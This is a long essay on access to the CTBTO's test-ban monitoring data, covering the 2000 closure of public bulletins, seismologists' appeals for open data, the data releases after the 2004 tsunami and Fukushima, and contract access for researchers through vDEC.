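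No government or official is on record as having ordered the closure. It most likely followed automatically from the member states' 1998 decision on access to the new centre's data. The bulletins came from an American-run experiment until February 2000, when an organisation belonging to all the signatories took them over. The centre in Arlington could hardly go on publishing data that the organisation in Vienna was supposed to restrict. The cut-off date of 20 February fits this explanation well. Since the Preparatory Commission is supposed to decide by consensus, the United States presumably accepted the rules that ended open access to its own centre.

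The closure came sooner than Gustafson's remarks had suggested. He had linked the permanent arrangement to the treaty's entry into force, which still has not happened. Scientists also had no access policy of their own until November 2000, when the Commission adopted the restrictive rules for contractors.

There was no technical need to end public access. The prototype went on collecting data and producing some bulletins to test software for Vienna, and was due to continue until early 2002. But it had only three analysts left and no longer produced a bulletin for every day, so a full public service would have needed more money.

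### What the catalogues lost

The ISC received the missing bulletin data two years later. In February 2002 the member states' Working Group B recommended releasing the seismic readings and locations from the Vienna bulletins for 2000 and 2001. The Commission approved this, and the ISC added the data to its printed and online catalogues (ISC, 2002). The release did not include the recordings.

The delay did little harm to the ISC. In May 2002 it was just finishing its analysis of earthquakes from July 2000, so the Vienna data arrived at about the time it needed them. The same delay would make the data useless to anyone responding to an earthquake and would seriously inconvenience a researcher studying a recent one.

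The IDC supplied 38 per cent of the station reports that the ISC could use for *mb* in its 2001 catalogue, more than any other source, according to Storchak (2004), in *Summary of the ISC Bulletin of Events of 2001*. Losing these reports would have removed a smaller share of the magnitudes, because larger earthquakes have plenty of other readings. It would have most affected small earthquakes and those in remote oceans.

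Storchak also estimates that, for shallow earthquakes, the IDC and ISC catalogues were nearly complete down to about magnitude 3.8, and the USGS catalogue down to 4.4. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so there are about four times as many above 3.8 as above 4.4 (10^0.6 ≈ 4). This gap partly reflects different rules for including events. The IDC includes events detected by only three stations, although Storchak describes the resulting locations as having low accuracy. The USGS did not routinely include such events, so its catalogue would have been shorter even with full access to the data.

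A technical failure stopped the IDC in Vienna from producing its bulletin for 12 days in 2001. Using other stations' readings, the ISC found a number of additional new earthquakes that the IDC would normally have reported first. This suggests that outsiders can recover some of the missing events, although they cannot recover an earthquake that only the monitoring network recorded well.

After the release of the 2000 and 2001 data, the CTBTO planned to withhold the 2002 data until the Commission had agreed on a general policy. The ISC evidently still received later data, since its summary for 2003 compares its own locations and magnitudes with the IDC's.

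It is less clear what happened to the USGS catalogue. North and Stead's graph stops in 1998, two years before the closure. *Analysis of IDC REB Bulletins with NEIC Seismological Bulletin* (Qorbani Chegeni, Alamneh and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison that CTBTO staff have begun between the Vienna bulletin and the USGS catalogue, but it covers 2004 to 2024, starting four years after the closure. A count of USGS magnitudes for each month of 1999 and 2000 would be a much better test. If the USGS lost the readings in 2000, the count should have dropped. If it did not drop, the USGS probably kept its access as a government agency or found other sources.

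Catalogues are also a poor measure of the loss to research. Compiling one takes only a few numbers from each recording, but a seismologist studying the Earth's interior may need the whole recording. Nobody can count the studies that scientists never attempted because the data were closed. The loss was probably greatest for infrasound and deep-ocean recordings, which are scarce elsewhere.

### The scientists' case for open data

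In 1997, well before the closure, a US National Research Council panel recommended that researchers get near real-time access to the monitoring data the United States received. Defence agencies had asked the panel to plan research on test ban monitoring. The panel noted that the rules on access were still undefined and urged the US government to adopt a policy of open distribution for scientific research.

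The panel based its case mainly on national security. It argued that researchers would notice faults in the data and could use real signals to develop better detection methods. It also thought that wide use would increase confidence in the system and help deter cheating. The argument about data quality is the most convincing, because independent users of any large dataset tend to find errors that its producers missed. It is harder to assess how much a few hundred academics would add to deterrence, since a state planning a test already has to worry about other governments' analysts.

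In 1999 the International Union of Geodesy and Geophysics (IUGG) took the request to the international level. In its *Resolutions of the Union and of the Associations*, the IUGG requested "open, free, and undelayed access" to all raw and processed waveform data. It wanted the IDC to make these data available to other seismological data centres, and it cited the treaty's clause on scientific exchange, Article IV, paragraph 10. It did not request radionuclide data, which are politically more sensitive and less useful to most geophysicists.

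The American Geophysical Union (AGU) and the Seismological Society of America, which together represented about 4,000 seismologists, went further that October. Their joint position, reproduced in AIP's *American Geophysical Union Statement on Monitoring the Test Ban Treaty* (1999), called for all of the network's data to be openly available "without any restriction or delay". They also argued that confidence in detecting violations depended partly on independent scientists, alongside the international network and national intelligence. If so, closing the data would weaken the independent scientists' contribution.

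The societies last revised the statement in April 2022. AGU's *Position Statement on Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* supports the "broadest interpretation" of the clause on science, including open distribution of data to "all potential users". It no longer mentions delay. The omission could be a deliberate concession or just a change of wording, but it allows for a compromise in which the CTBTO publishes recordings after some months.

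### Letters to Vienna

The most persistent requests came from the International Federation of Digital Seismograph Networks (FDSN), whose members operate seismic stations and share their recordings. At a meeting in Japan in January 2001, a CTBTO staff member advised the federation to win governments' support for releasing data to scientists, according to the FDSN (2001). The advice was sensible because the Secretariat could not change the rules by itself.

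The federation then drafted a letter asking Wolfgang Hoffmann, the head of the CTBTO, for seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound data. According to *Report from the FDSN Chair* (Fukao, 2002), a member of Italy's National Data Centre suggested sending it first to the chair of Working Group B, and the letter went out in June 2001. The release of bulletin data to the ISC followed within a year, possibly in response to such pressure, but it was far less than the federation had asked for.

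In March 2003 the federation's new chair, Domenico Giardini, wrote again to request full and unrestricted release. Four months later, the FDSN (2003) noted in its minutes that there was still no reply and that the letter was on hold until the next meeting of Working Group B. The IUGG had meanwhile reduced its demands. In its 2003 resolution, it asked for some data in near real time after catastrophic earthquakes, and for continuous recordings only after a delay.

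The federation's working group on the test ban discussed whether to do the same. Some members feared that if they asked for too little, the CTBTO would agree and then consider its obligations met. Another suggestion was to make several requests and let the CTBTO choose. Lyons (2003), in *Report of FDSN Working Group 4 Meeting*, says the group settled on one request, phrased as a humanitarian appeal that the Secretariat would find impossible to refuse.

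This brought no quick answer either. In September 2004 Giardini complained of "the continued reluctance of the CTBTO to even respond" and asked whether the working group should disband. The FDSN (2004) decided to keep it and continue asking. Some CTBTO staff attended the federation's meetings, and one had joined the working group in 2003. But only the member states could grant this request, and the federation's minutes record no formal reply from them.

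The federation asked Australia and Canada directly for recordings from their stations. By July 2003, Australia was sending data from its part of the monitoring network in real time. Talks with Canada were still going on in 2004, when the federation decided to seek similar agreements with other host states.

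## Releases in emergencies: the 2004 tsunami and Fukushima

In September 2004 the seismologists' federation was still asking the CTBTO for data and getting no answer. On 26 December an earthquake off Sumatra caused a tsunami that killed more than 230,000 people around the Indian Ocean, and within ten weeks the member states agreed to send live recordings to tsunami warning centres. They made no similar arrangement for radioactivity data. When the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan began leaking in March 2011, the CTBTO had no authority to publish its measurements, and several governments published them instead.

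### Live data for tsunami warnings

Seventy-eight of the network's stations detected the 2004 earthquake, according to the Arms Control Association's *CTBTO Releases Test Ban Monitoring Data for Tsunami Warning*. The IDC sent the data in near real time to subscribing member states, including Indonesia and Thailand. But the recipients were mostly institutes that study earthquakes or radiation, and few were responsible for warning people on the coast. India, one of the countries hit hardest, could not receive the data because it had not signed the treaty.

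Member states had already held workshops in London, Berlin and Sopron, Hungary, on other uses of the data, such as warning aircraft of volcanic eruptions and directing relief after earthquakes, but these had led to little before the tsunami. At a special session on 4 March 2005, the Preparatory Commission told the Secretariat to start trial deliveries of seismic and hydroacoustic data to national authorities and to international warning organisations that UNESCO, the UN's science and culture agency, recognised (CTBTO, 2005). Until then, nobody outside the member governments had received current data. The release to the International Seismological Centre in 2002 had covered only old bulletins.

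Some governments objected that the treaty provides for giving data only to States Parties. The United States and others replied that it contains no explicit ban on giving data to other organisations. Brazil and Argentina worried that a round-the-clock service would remove one of the United States' reasons to reconsider its refusal to ratify the treaty, because it depended on the network. This was a weak argument against tsunami warnings in particular, because the United States already received all the data as a signatory. One Western diplomat called it "the wrong issue to play politics with". China and Israel, usually cautious about confidentiality, did not oppose the release.

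Other states feared that the CTBTO would turn into a disaster warning service. To reassure them, the Commission wrote into its decision that the work must not "divert or change" its task of building the verification system. Cost was a minor concern. A confidential Secretariat paper put it at no less than $250,000 a year, about a quarter of one per cent of the 2005 budget.

During 2005 the Secretariat sent test data to centres in Japan, Hawaii and Malaysia, according to an old annual report on the CTBTO's website (CTBTO, 2022). The centres confirmed that the data helped them identify dangerous earthquakes and issue warnings faster. In September 2006 Working Group B recommended a permanent service (CTBTO, 2006), which the Commission approved at its session of 13 to 17 November (Scoop, *CTBTO Preparatory Commission concludes session*, 2006). The tests had taken 68 days to authorise, and the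 permanent service nearly two years.

The CTBTO's *Standard Agreement on the Provision of Data for Tsunami Warning Purposes* (2007) allows a centre to use the data only for tsunami warnings and requires it to keep them "strictly confidential" and not pass them on. The centre's scientists need written permission to share tsunami research in which the data are recognisable. These obligations continue after the agreement ends. The centre pays nothing, but the CTBTO takes no responsibility for the quality or timeliness of the data.

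Host states kept some control over the auxiliary seismic stations, which they normally pay to run. A host can authorise the Secretariat in advance to include its station in any agreement. Otherwise the warning centre has to ask for permission, and the CTBTO supplies a model letter for this.

In April 2011 the CTBTO had eight agreements to share data with tsunami warning centres. It now has agreements with 23 centres in 22 countries, most recently Peru in December 2025, according to the CTBTO's *Tsunami Early Warning*. The CTBTO says its data can give a centre up to three minutes more warning than some other sources. In three minutes, a person walking briskly, at about 1.5 metres a second, covers 270 metres, which could be enough to escape the wave on a steep coast. The gain is probably smaller where a country has many seismometers of its own.

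All 22 countries with agreements have signed the treaty, so their governments were already entitled to the data. The agreements have mainly moved data from one institution to another within member states, and India still does not have one. Seismologists gained even less, because the agreements do not let anyone use the recordings for general research. In 2003 they had planned to phrase their own request as a humanitarian appeal, and they were right that this kind of appeal would persuade governments.

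### The first readings from Takasaki

The magnitude 9.0 earthquake off north-eastern Japan on 11 March 2011 tested these arrangements. All 140 of the network's working seismic stations recorded it. According to the CTBTO, Japanese authorities said the network's data helped them issue tsunami warnings within a few minutes, and Australia, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and the United States also used the data for their warnings.

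The tsunami also crippled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant, which began releasing radioactivity on 12 March. When television stations around the world showed the first explosion at 07:30 Vienna time that morning, Austria's weather service, ZAMG, had already set up a computer model to forecast where the radioactivity would go. ZAMG had full access to the monitoring data because it also runs Austria's National Data Centre. Gerhard Wotawa, who managed ZAMG's response and had worked at the IDC until 2009, described these events that September in a CTBTO magazine (CTBTO, 2011).

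The Secretariat made its own daily forecast of the plume's movement. Its staff did not know how much radioactivity was escaping, so they assumed a steady release with the same total as a one-kilotonne nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, about 10¹⁶ becquerels (radioactive decays per second). They left out radioactive decay and rain, which washes particles out of the air. The forecasts could therefore predict when the plume would reach a place but not how much radiation it would bring. Stoehlker, Nikkinen and Gheddou (2011), in *Detection of Radionuclides Emitted During the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, write that the staff posted the results on the IDC's secure website for authorised users.

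The nearest monitoring station was at Takasaki, about 200 kilometres south-west of the plant. Accounts differ on when it first detected the accident. The CTBTO's web pages give 12 March; Stoehlker and colleagues, who worked for the CTBTO, give 13 March; and a German official writing in the CTBTO's magazine gives 15 March.

The station's routine probably explains the difference. Each filter collects particles for 24 hours, stands for 24 hours and is then measured for 24 hours. The filter listed as the first detection collected particles from 12 to 13 March. It was clean, but the detector picked up radiation from contaminated air that had entered the building and from contamination on its own shielding. On the normal schedule, the detector would have measured that filter on 14 and 15 March, so the plume probably reached Takasaki on one of those days.

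Power cuts then stopped the detector's cooling, and the operator had to switch the detector off. Staff in Vienna told the operator to carry a dose meter and not to touch the samples. They also had the air flow reduced from 900 to 300 cubic metres an hour to limit contamination of the equipment. The table gives the results that Stoehlker and colleagues later published, converted to becquerels per cubic metre of air.

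| Sampling ended | Iodine-131 | Caesium-137 | Condition of the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March | 0.0027 | 0.0007 | Came from contaminated air and shielding, not the filter |
| 15 March | – | – | Power cut; most radioactive filter, never properly measured |
| 16 March | 15 | 5.6 | Measured for about an hour with a degraded detector |
| 17 March | 0.056 | 0.016 | |
| 18 March | 0.044 | 0.012 | |

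The iodine reading for 16 March was about 270 times the reading for 17 March. The operator found with a hand-held meter that the 15 March filter was even more radioactive, but transport regulations prevented it from being sent to a laboratory. The network's best-placed station therefore had no proper measurement for the most important day.

The IDC sent each day's radiation data and analyses to the member states. Butler's *Radiation Data from Japanese Disaster Starts to Filter out* reported in mid-March that the CTBTO could not give them to the public. The member states had authorised it to share data for tsunami warnings, and it had helped to warn coastal populations on 11 March, but they had not given it a role in monitoring nuclear accidents.

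### The requests of 17 March

On 17 March the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the World Health Organization (WHO) asked for the data. By the next day the CTBTO had started sharing measurements and analyses with both. AFP's *Nuclear specialists share Japan radioactivity data* (2011) reported that day that there had been public calls for their release.

In 2005 the Commission had needed a special session to approve even a trial release of tsunami data. The CTBTO announcement about the IAEA and WHO mentions no such session, although it says that Tibor Tóth, the Executive Secretary, had written to member states about their own continued access. More than 180 governments could hardly have reached a formal consensus in a day, so the Secretariat probably went ahead with informal support. If so, the rules were more flexible in an emergency than the lack of a mandate suggested, at least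 when the recipient was another international organisation.

A year later Denis Flory, a deputy head of the IAEA, gave a different account. The CTBTO's *One year after Fukushima* (2012) quotes him as saying that his agency had received CTBTO data "within the first hour of the accident". He can hardly have meant radionuclide measurements, because the plant had not yet released anything and a filter takes days to process. He may have been thinking of seismic data, or of informal contacts between the two organisations, which are based in the same complex in Vienna.

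The announcement also said that experts in more than 1,200 academic and scientific institutions were receiving the data, and that more institutions were getting access on request. The CTBTO's magazine later gave almost the same number, "close to 1,200", for authorised users. The magazine's description is more plausible, because 120 states were using their access at the time, and the limit of six institutions per state that the CTBTO gave in about 2013 would have allowed them at most 720 institutions. A scientist reading the announcement might have concluded that any university could apply, when users needed a government's nomination.

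The *New York Times* published one of the CTBTO's plume forecasts the same day. It showed the plume reaching the Aleutian Islands on 17 March and southern California late on 18 March. Physics Today's *UN predicts course of radiation plume from Japan's beleaguered reactors* (2011) reported that the CTBTO had released the forecast, but The Stranger's *The Path of the Plume* (2011) said the newspaper had "obtained" it. Since the Secretariat posted its forecasts on the secure website, an authorised user probably passed this one on.

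The leak illustrates a difficulty with partial secrecy. Newspaper readers saw a forecast of a plume heading for California, but the forecast did not include radiation levels, and its assumptions made it useless for estimating them. Readers had to rely on officials' assurances that the plume would be harmless.

From 24 March the IAEA in turn gave the CTBTO figures on how much radioactivity the plant was releasing, according to the CTBTO's *International organizations to re-assess nuclear emergency response framework*. The Secretariat could then begin to estimate amounts of radioactivity as well as arrival times.

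### Governments that published the data themselves

Austria decided to publish within days of the accident. Alexander Kmentt, the foreign ministry's director for disarmament, recalled "a very short discussion" once it was clear that the CTBTO had relevant data. Columbia Journalism Review's *Nuclear knowledge* (2013), which quotes Kmentt, attributes the decision to strong anti-nuclear feeling in Austria and memories of Chernobyl. Peter Rickwood, who wrote the article, had been a CTBTO press officer during the crisis and had since founded an organisation to help journalists cover nuclear issues.

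ZAMG put forecasts on its website, along with summaries of what the monitoring stations had found. WeatherOnline's *Accident in the Japanese NPP Fukushima* (2011) carried an update of 25 March explaining that a detection at a CTBTO station did not mean the radioactivity there was harmful. Visitors to ZAMG's site downloaded a few terabytes a day, while the whole monitoring network was sending about 10 gigabytes a day to Vienna. Most of these visitors were in Japan and were evidently looking abroad for information about their own country. The United States came second and Austria third.

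Germany's Federal Office for Radiation Protection (BfS) also published network data regularly, alongside results from German stations of similar sensitivity. Wolfgang Weiss, who was responsible for radiation protection at the office, wrote in the CTBTO's magazine that daily hits on the office's website rose from about 30,000 to more than a million in the first week. He later put the peak at 1.3 million. Even very small readings were useful to some Europeans, who were so alarmed that they were buying iodine tablets to protect their thyroid glands from radioactive iodine.

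The Philippines released measurements from the monitoring station at Tanay through its nuclear research institute. Vietnamese media reported them regularly, so the Philippine government's decision also informed the public in Vietnam. In the days after the accident began, more than 600 media outlets cited CTBTO data, according to the organisation's own log. The CTBTO could not publish the data, but its press office spent a lot of time explaining them to reporters.

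The United States released findings from a monitoring station on its own territory. On 18 March the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy issued a joint statement that no radiation levels of concern had reached the country. The Los Angeles Times' *Radiation from Fukushima plant detected in Sacramento, EPA says* (2011) reported that a station in Sacramento had detected xenon-133. However, Medical Xpress (2011) reported that the Sacramento station had detected radioactive iodine, tellurium and caesium, and that a laboratory in Washington State had detected the xenon. The version of the statement kept online by the EPA (2011) includes a note about differences between the detections in the two states, so the agencies had probably mixed up the sites at first. The mistake did not matter for public health, but it shows how easily officials can garble such data in a hurry.

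It is uncertain whether these governments had the right to publish, and the treaty's clause on data received "in confidence" did not settle the question. Lars-Erik De Geer, research director of Sweden's defence research institute and a former head of radionuclide development at the CTBTO, told Butler that Swedish law allowed his country to "do what we want with the data", but he also called the data's confidentiality a "grey zone". Wotawa believed that Austria had the right to use the data.

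De Geer said that "certain member states want all data to be classified", but he did not name them. No government is on record as objecting to the Austrian, German or Philippine releases. Brazil and Argentina had opposed sharing tsunami data in 2005, but their reasons concerned American ratification and do not show that they opposed releasing radiation measurements six years later. Wotawa wrote that publication had caused neither panic nor "international outrage". He was defending his own institute's decision, but nobody seems to have produced evidence against his claim.

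### The arguments about what to release

De Geer said that all of the data "should be totally open" and complained that even the tsunami data "took years of discussion" to release. Kmentt accepted a need for secrecy when states suspected a nuclear test, but thought that in a nuclear accident the public's need for information was far more important. He called releasing the relevant data in that case a "no brainer".

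Kmentt's rule was easy to apply to Fukushima, because everyone knew where the radioactivity came from. Measurements at Takasaki confirmed the source by showing roughly equal amounts of caesium-134 and caesium-137. Reactors build up caesium-134 over time, whereas nuclear tests produce very little. A small leak of xenon from an unknown source would be much harder to classify. Somebody would have to decide whether it came from an accident or a test before deciding whether to publish, and the treaty leaves that judgement to the member states. A government that wanted to keep the data secret could say that the question was still open.

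It is also unclear how far the existing rules matched this distinction. Butler wrote that the CTBTO had a mandate to release radionuclide data on nuclear tests but not on accidents, which is nearly the opposite of what Kmentt wanted. He gave North Korea as an example, so he may have been describing the organisation's public statements after a test there. The contractor policy, by contrast, specifically withholds IDC products on verification cases.

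Lassina Zerbo, who ran the IDC, was more careful and did not call for publication. He told Butler that the CTBTO had the only truly worldwide radionuclide network and would be well placed to help monitor nuclear accidents for radiation protection. Only the member states, for whom Zerbo worked, could give it that role.

Weiss made the most detailed proposal, in the September issue of the CTBTO's magazine. He suggested that the CTBTO supply checked measurements and forecasts, while health and radiation agencies explain the risks and advise the public. This would largely answer the worry that a test ban organisation might end up giving medical advice. He called sharing the data with the IAEA and other international bodies a very good first step but not enough, and wanted the wider scientific community to have it too.

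Weiss's best argument was that sharing the data would improve monitoring of the treaty itself. Fukushima gave meteorologists a rare chance to follow a substance around the world from a known starting point. They could compare their models with the measurements to learn, for instance, how radioactivity had crossed into the southern hemisphere so quickly. Better models would then help the CTBTO trace radioactivity from a secret nuclear test back to its source. Weiss had a personal interest, since he also chaired the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), which wanted the data. But the argument does not depend on that interest, and it gives even governments that care only about detecting tests a reason to share data.

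### What the data showed about the reactors

The experts who had access to the data in mid-March thought a large meltdown had probably not happened. De Geer told Butler that the data showed a lot of iodine, caesium and xenon, which escape easily from hot fuel. The data did not show high levels of less volatile elements such as zirconium and barium, which the Chernobyl reactor had released into the air in 1986. He thought most of the radioactivity had come from operators releasing pressure and from hydrogen explosions in the reactor buildings. Butler warned that this assessment might change as more data arrived.

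The fuel in three reactors melted within days of the earthquake. Stoehlker and colleagues later concluded from the early detection of tellurium-132, which indicates temperatures above 1,000°C, that the fuel had been damaged shortly after the earthquake and tsunami. Weiss cited niobium-95 and ruthenium-103 as early signs of a meltdown.

De Geer had described the measurements correctly, but they did not settle whether the fuel had melted. The stations eventually found zirconium and barium, although Stoehlker and colleagues note that most of the release was gaseous and that the solid material was "well contained". The reactor core at Chernobyl had been open to the air, whereas at Fukushima the fuel could melt while most of the less volatile elements stayed inside the plant. Their absence from filters hundreds of kilometres away was therefore poor evidence that the fuel was intact. The contamination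 and power cuts at Takasaki made the early data even harder to interpret.

If the CTBTO had published all its data immediately, the first result might therefore have been more headlines saying that there had been no large meltdown. Independent specialists might also have noticed the tellurium and corrected the mistake sooner, though there is some evidence that this would not have happened automatically. American agencies announced in March that they had found tellurium-132 at Sacramento, but the news report presented this as a question of risk to people in the United States, not as a clue to the state of the reactors.

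Openness had a clearer benefit in estimating how much radioactivity had escaped. ZAMG published the first such estimate on 22 March, according to Wotawa. It used CTBTO measurements and its model to work backwards from the radioactivity at the stations to the amount released from the plant. A French institute published similar figures the next day, and the Japanese authorities did so on 12 April.

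ZAMG estimated that 4 × 10¹⁶ becquerels of caesium-137 were released over the first few days. In June the Japanese government gave a total of 1.5 × 10¹⁶. The Scientist's *Fukushima Radiation Worse Then Feared* reported that a later study, using sensors around the world, put the release at 3.5 × 10¹⁶. ZAMG's rough early figure was within about 15 per cent of the later study's, while the Japanese government's was less than half of it. The close agreement may be partly luck, because ZAMG had very few measurements and was covering a shorter period. But its estimate gave the public an independent check on the Japanese government when few others were available.

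Wotawa also found that large releases must have begun by 12 March, much earlier than the plant's operator had first reported, because the radioactivity could not otherwise have reached California so soon. Outsiders can find such contradictions only if they are given the data.

### Numbers that needed an explanation

Some of the raw results would have misled people who did not know how the stations worked. The particle filters catch iodine only when it is attached to dust, but most of the iodine in the air was a gas. The Ring of Five, an informal European network with equipment that could collect both forms, found that on average about 77 per cent of the iodine-131 was gaseous. Stoehlker and colleagues therefore suggest a correction factor of about four, which raises the Takasaki reading for 16 March from 15 to around 60 becquerels per cubic metre. A dose estimate based on the published figure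 would have been far too low.

The IDC's reports could also mislead readers. Its software could not properly handle substances that form from the decay of others while a sample is waiting, so it listed their half-life as 9.9999 years. One of these was iodine-132, whose half-life is a little over two hours. Authorised users could learn that the number was a placeholder, but a member of the public might have thought that a short-lived substance would contaminate the ground for decades.

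These problems are a better reason to publish explanations with the data than to keep the data closed, because the correction for iodine came from measurements outside the CTBTO's network. Austria and Germany showed that an institute with the right expertise could publish usable summaries within days. Their success is weaker evidence of what would happen if a government released thousands of unexplained spectra.

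### What residents, scientists and governments lacked

People living near the plant needed to know which towns and roads were contaminated, but the CTBTO's network was too sparse to show this. It had 63 working radionuclide stations, about one for every 8 million square kilometres of the Earth's surface, an area larger than Australia. Only two were in Japan, and the one at Takasaki was far outside the evacuation area. Even if the CTBTO had published all its data immediately, the data would have given residents little help in choosing an escape route.

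American military aircraft took more useful measurements from 17 to 19 March, when they surveyed the area within 45 kilometres of the plant. The results showed that people about 25 kilometres to the north-west would receive a year's permitted dose within eight hours. Some residents were moving into that area. Japan's nuclear regulator and science ministry had the results but did not release them in time, as Tsukimori (2012) reported for Reuters. Secrecy within their own government was far more dangerous for these residents than the CTBTO's rules.

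People in other countries mainly needed to know whether the plume would harm them. The network was very useful for determining this because it could detect tiny amounts of radioactivity over a whole hemisphere. Its stations picked up the plume across North America nine days after the accident and in Iceland three days later, always at levels far too low to be dangerous. Austria, Germany, the Philippines and the United States published enough to reassure their own populations and many others. People in countries that published nothing could read those four countries' websites if they knew where to look and understood the language.

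Scientists without government access could follow the plume through ZAMG's summaries, but without the full set of measurements they could not check the spectra themselves or test a model against every station. They also had no good substitute for the distant stations. Brumfiel (2011) reported on 24 March that radiation levels at the plant were too high for anyone to inspect it directly, and that the sensor network might be the only way to measure what had happened. The lack of access was therefore more serious than it would have been in an accident that investigators could inspect.

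Governments had the least reason to complain, since any member state could have the data. The number of states using their access rose from 120 in mid-March to 130 in April, which still left more than 50 without access during the accident. The IAEA and the WHO, which were supposed to advise those governments, had to ask for the data nearly a week after the earthquake because nobody had arranged for them to get it automatically.

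### What changed after 2011

The member states fixed the problem for international organisations. By March 2012 the IAEA had permanent access to the CTBTO's data, according to Flory. That year the CTBTO also joined the Inter-Agency Committee on Radiological and Nuclear Emergencies, a group of international organisations set up after Chernobyl and coordinated by the IAEA. Under the committee's joint emergency plan, the CTBTO can supply measurements and forecasts of a plume. The CTBTO has also signed a practical arrangement with the IAEA, according to its *Nuclear Emergency Response*. In another accident, the two organisations should not have to work out the basic terms of cooperation during the first week.

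The Secretariat also improved its equipment and procedures to make measurements faster and more reliable. Japan contributed more than $730,000 to improve the forecasting of airborne radioactivity. Its ambassador thanked the CTBTO for showing member states that radiation levels were far below those that could harm health. His remarks concerned information given to governments and did not express support for a public database.

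No comparable rule gives the public a right to radionuclide data after an accident. Under the new arrangements, the CTBTO sends data to organisations that may then inform people, much as it sends data to warning centres under the tsunami agreements. In each case the recipient has a recognised task and decides what to tell everyone else. If another reactor leaked, the public would probably still depend on governments such as Austria's to publish the network's measurements.

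Scientists received some of the Fukushima data by other routes. CTBTO staff published the daily Takasaki results within months, along with graphs for the whole network. UNSCEAR obtained measurements of radioactivity in the air from 15 March to 24 May 2011. Weiss told a CTBTO conference that the committee had reviewed them internally under special arrangements. The committee relied particularly on the ratios between different radioactive substances to work out what had escaped and how much, for a report due in 2013. This gave the public an assessment based on the data, but not necessarily the data themselves. Other researchers could apply for a contract through the virtual Data Exploitation Centre, which the CTBTO had created by June 2011.

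By March 2012 the IAEA's own Fukushima monitoring database held more than a million measurements from different sources. The CTBTO had found Fukushima radioactivity in just over 1,600 samples, which would have been a tiny part of the database even if the IAEA had included them all. Dense local measurements are needed to show whether a particular village is safe, while the CTBTO's few, very sensitive stations are better at following a plume across an ocean. Because the IAEA drew on many suppliers, it could assemble a detailed record of the accident without the agreement of the CTBTO's member states.

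## The virtual Data Exploitation Centre: access for scientists under contract

The CTBTO supplies data under free contracts through the virtual Data Exploitation Centre (vDEC), the main route for scientists who have no access through a government. Some host countries publish their own stations' recordings without a contract, but vDEC covers all four types of station, including the radionuclide stations whose measurements outsiders struggled to get during the Fukushima accident.

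### A policy for hired researchers

vDEC has no access policy of its own. The CTBTO's *vDec*, the web page for applicants, links instead to the rules for the Secretariat's contractors, which go back to the member states' decision of November 2000.

Those rules were meant for organisations that are, in the CTBTO's wording, "contracted by the PTS to do work for the PTS", meaning the Secretariat. A biologist who counts whales does not work for the Secretariat in any ordinary sense. But the policy also lets contractors use the data "for the purposes stated in the contracts", and it does not limit those purposes. The Secretariat can therefore sign a contract with the biologist's university that names whale research as the purpose and sets the price at zero. This makes the university a contractor under the existing policy.

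This probably saved the Secretariat a long negotiation, since a new policy for outside scientists would have needed consensus among the member states. But it left independent researchers with terms meant for consultants. A client who pays for a study can reasonably expect to see the results first and keep control of its data. The same terms are harder to justify when the researcher chose the question and somebody else is paying.

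The member states justified the policy as a way to develop the monitoring system, so a government that disliked the arrangement could also argue that whale research does nothing to serve that purpose. No government is on record as making this argument, and the CTBTO tells applicants that the member states approved the terms.

The CTBTO launched vDEC in 2011, according to *Civil and Scientific applications of CTBTO infrasound technology* (2019), an abstract by its staff. The CTBTO's *Science and Technology 2011* (2011), a brochure inviting papers for a conference that June, calls the platform new. Organisers normally invite papers months ahead, so the CTBTO had probably planned vDEC before the Fukushima accident in March.

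Attitudes had been changing for some years. In *Beyond the bomb* (Oleson, 2015), IDC director Randy Bell said that there had once been concern about using the data for anything except test monitoring, but that the 2004 tsunami quickly persuaded member states that the data should serve society more widely. vDEC came more than six years after the tsunami, so there were probably other reasons for creating it. The conference had one panel on partnership projects that vDEC would make possible and another on outside funding for research and development, which suggests that the Secretariat hoped partners would bring expertise and money.

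### From application to data

The CTBTO's *For Researchers and Experts* gives tracking whale sounds and improving machine-learning methods for detecting events as examples of suitable purposes. The subject should therefore not be a problem for a university's marine biology department that wants recordings from the hydrophones in the Indian Ocean to study whale migration.

The university has to apply, because the programme is open "as a general rule" to organisations, not individuals. The biologists fill in a web form and send an email describing the project and explaining why they need the data. IDC staff then check that the project is scientifically viable and fits the policy. The CTBTO tells applicants to allow two to four weeks for a response.

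If the Secretariat approves the project, everyone taking part in the research and the person legally responsible for the university must sign a confidentiality contract. The biologists can't start until the university's lawyers approve the contract, which at some universities could easily take longer than the Secretariat's review.

The contract names up to three people who may request data, and the CTBTO requires their nationalities. Only these people can get technical help. They may be able to use an automatic request system, in which case the Secretariat monitors what they take. Otherwise, IDC staff handle each request by hand.

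The university gets only the data it needs, for a set region and period. If its contract covers 2015 to 2020 and the biologists discover that the whales changed course in 2021, they need an amendment, which the procedures allow if the need was not foreseeable at the start. The data come with no guarantee of quality, and access ends with the contract.

The biologists can also request IDC products such as the Reviewed Event Bulletin. The policy excludes screened bulletins and products on specific verification cases for them too. This does not affect a whale study, but it matters to a seismologist who wants to know how often the screening tests fail to recognise an earthquake.

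Civilian scientific archives sometimes have similar entry requirements. *The ASIM Mission on the International Space Station* (2019) describes instruments that observe lightning and related flashes from orbit. Scientists can use the mission's data centre once their project is approved and they have signed a data-use agreement, and most projects are expected to need only part of the data. Since these requirements also apply to lightning data, which are not militarily secret, the CTBTO's application procedure is by itself weak evidence that the organisation is protecting a military secret. A small staff might want to know who is using its data and why, whatever the subject.

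The two archives differ more in who makes the rules. A team of scientists sets the space mission's access policy, subject to approval by the European Space Agency, while governments set the CTBTO's. The team also expects projects to benefit the mission's science, for instance by contributing ground measurements. vDEC users have to give less in return, mainly an acknowledgement and an early look at their results.

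### Review before publication

Researchers may publish their findings but not the raw data. The current terms look slightly stricter on this than the policy behind them. Under the policy, contractors "should not" redistribute data but may include as much in a paper as they need to show the scientific result. Under the terms on the vDEC page, they "shall not" redistribute data and may not publish any of it in raw form. A filtered trace in a figure is presumably still acceptable, since papers would otherwise be very hard to illustrate.

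Before publishing a paper or giving a presentation, the researchers have to send the Secretariat a copy. The Secretariat checks that the publication is "limited to the reflection of scientific achievements only". If it raises no objection within five working days of receiving the copy, the work counts as approved. The paper should carry a disclaimer that the Secretariat is not responsible for the author's views.

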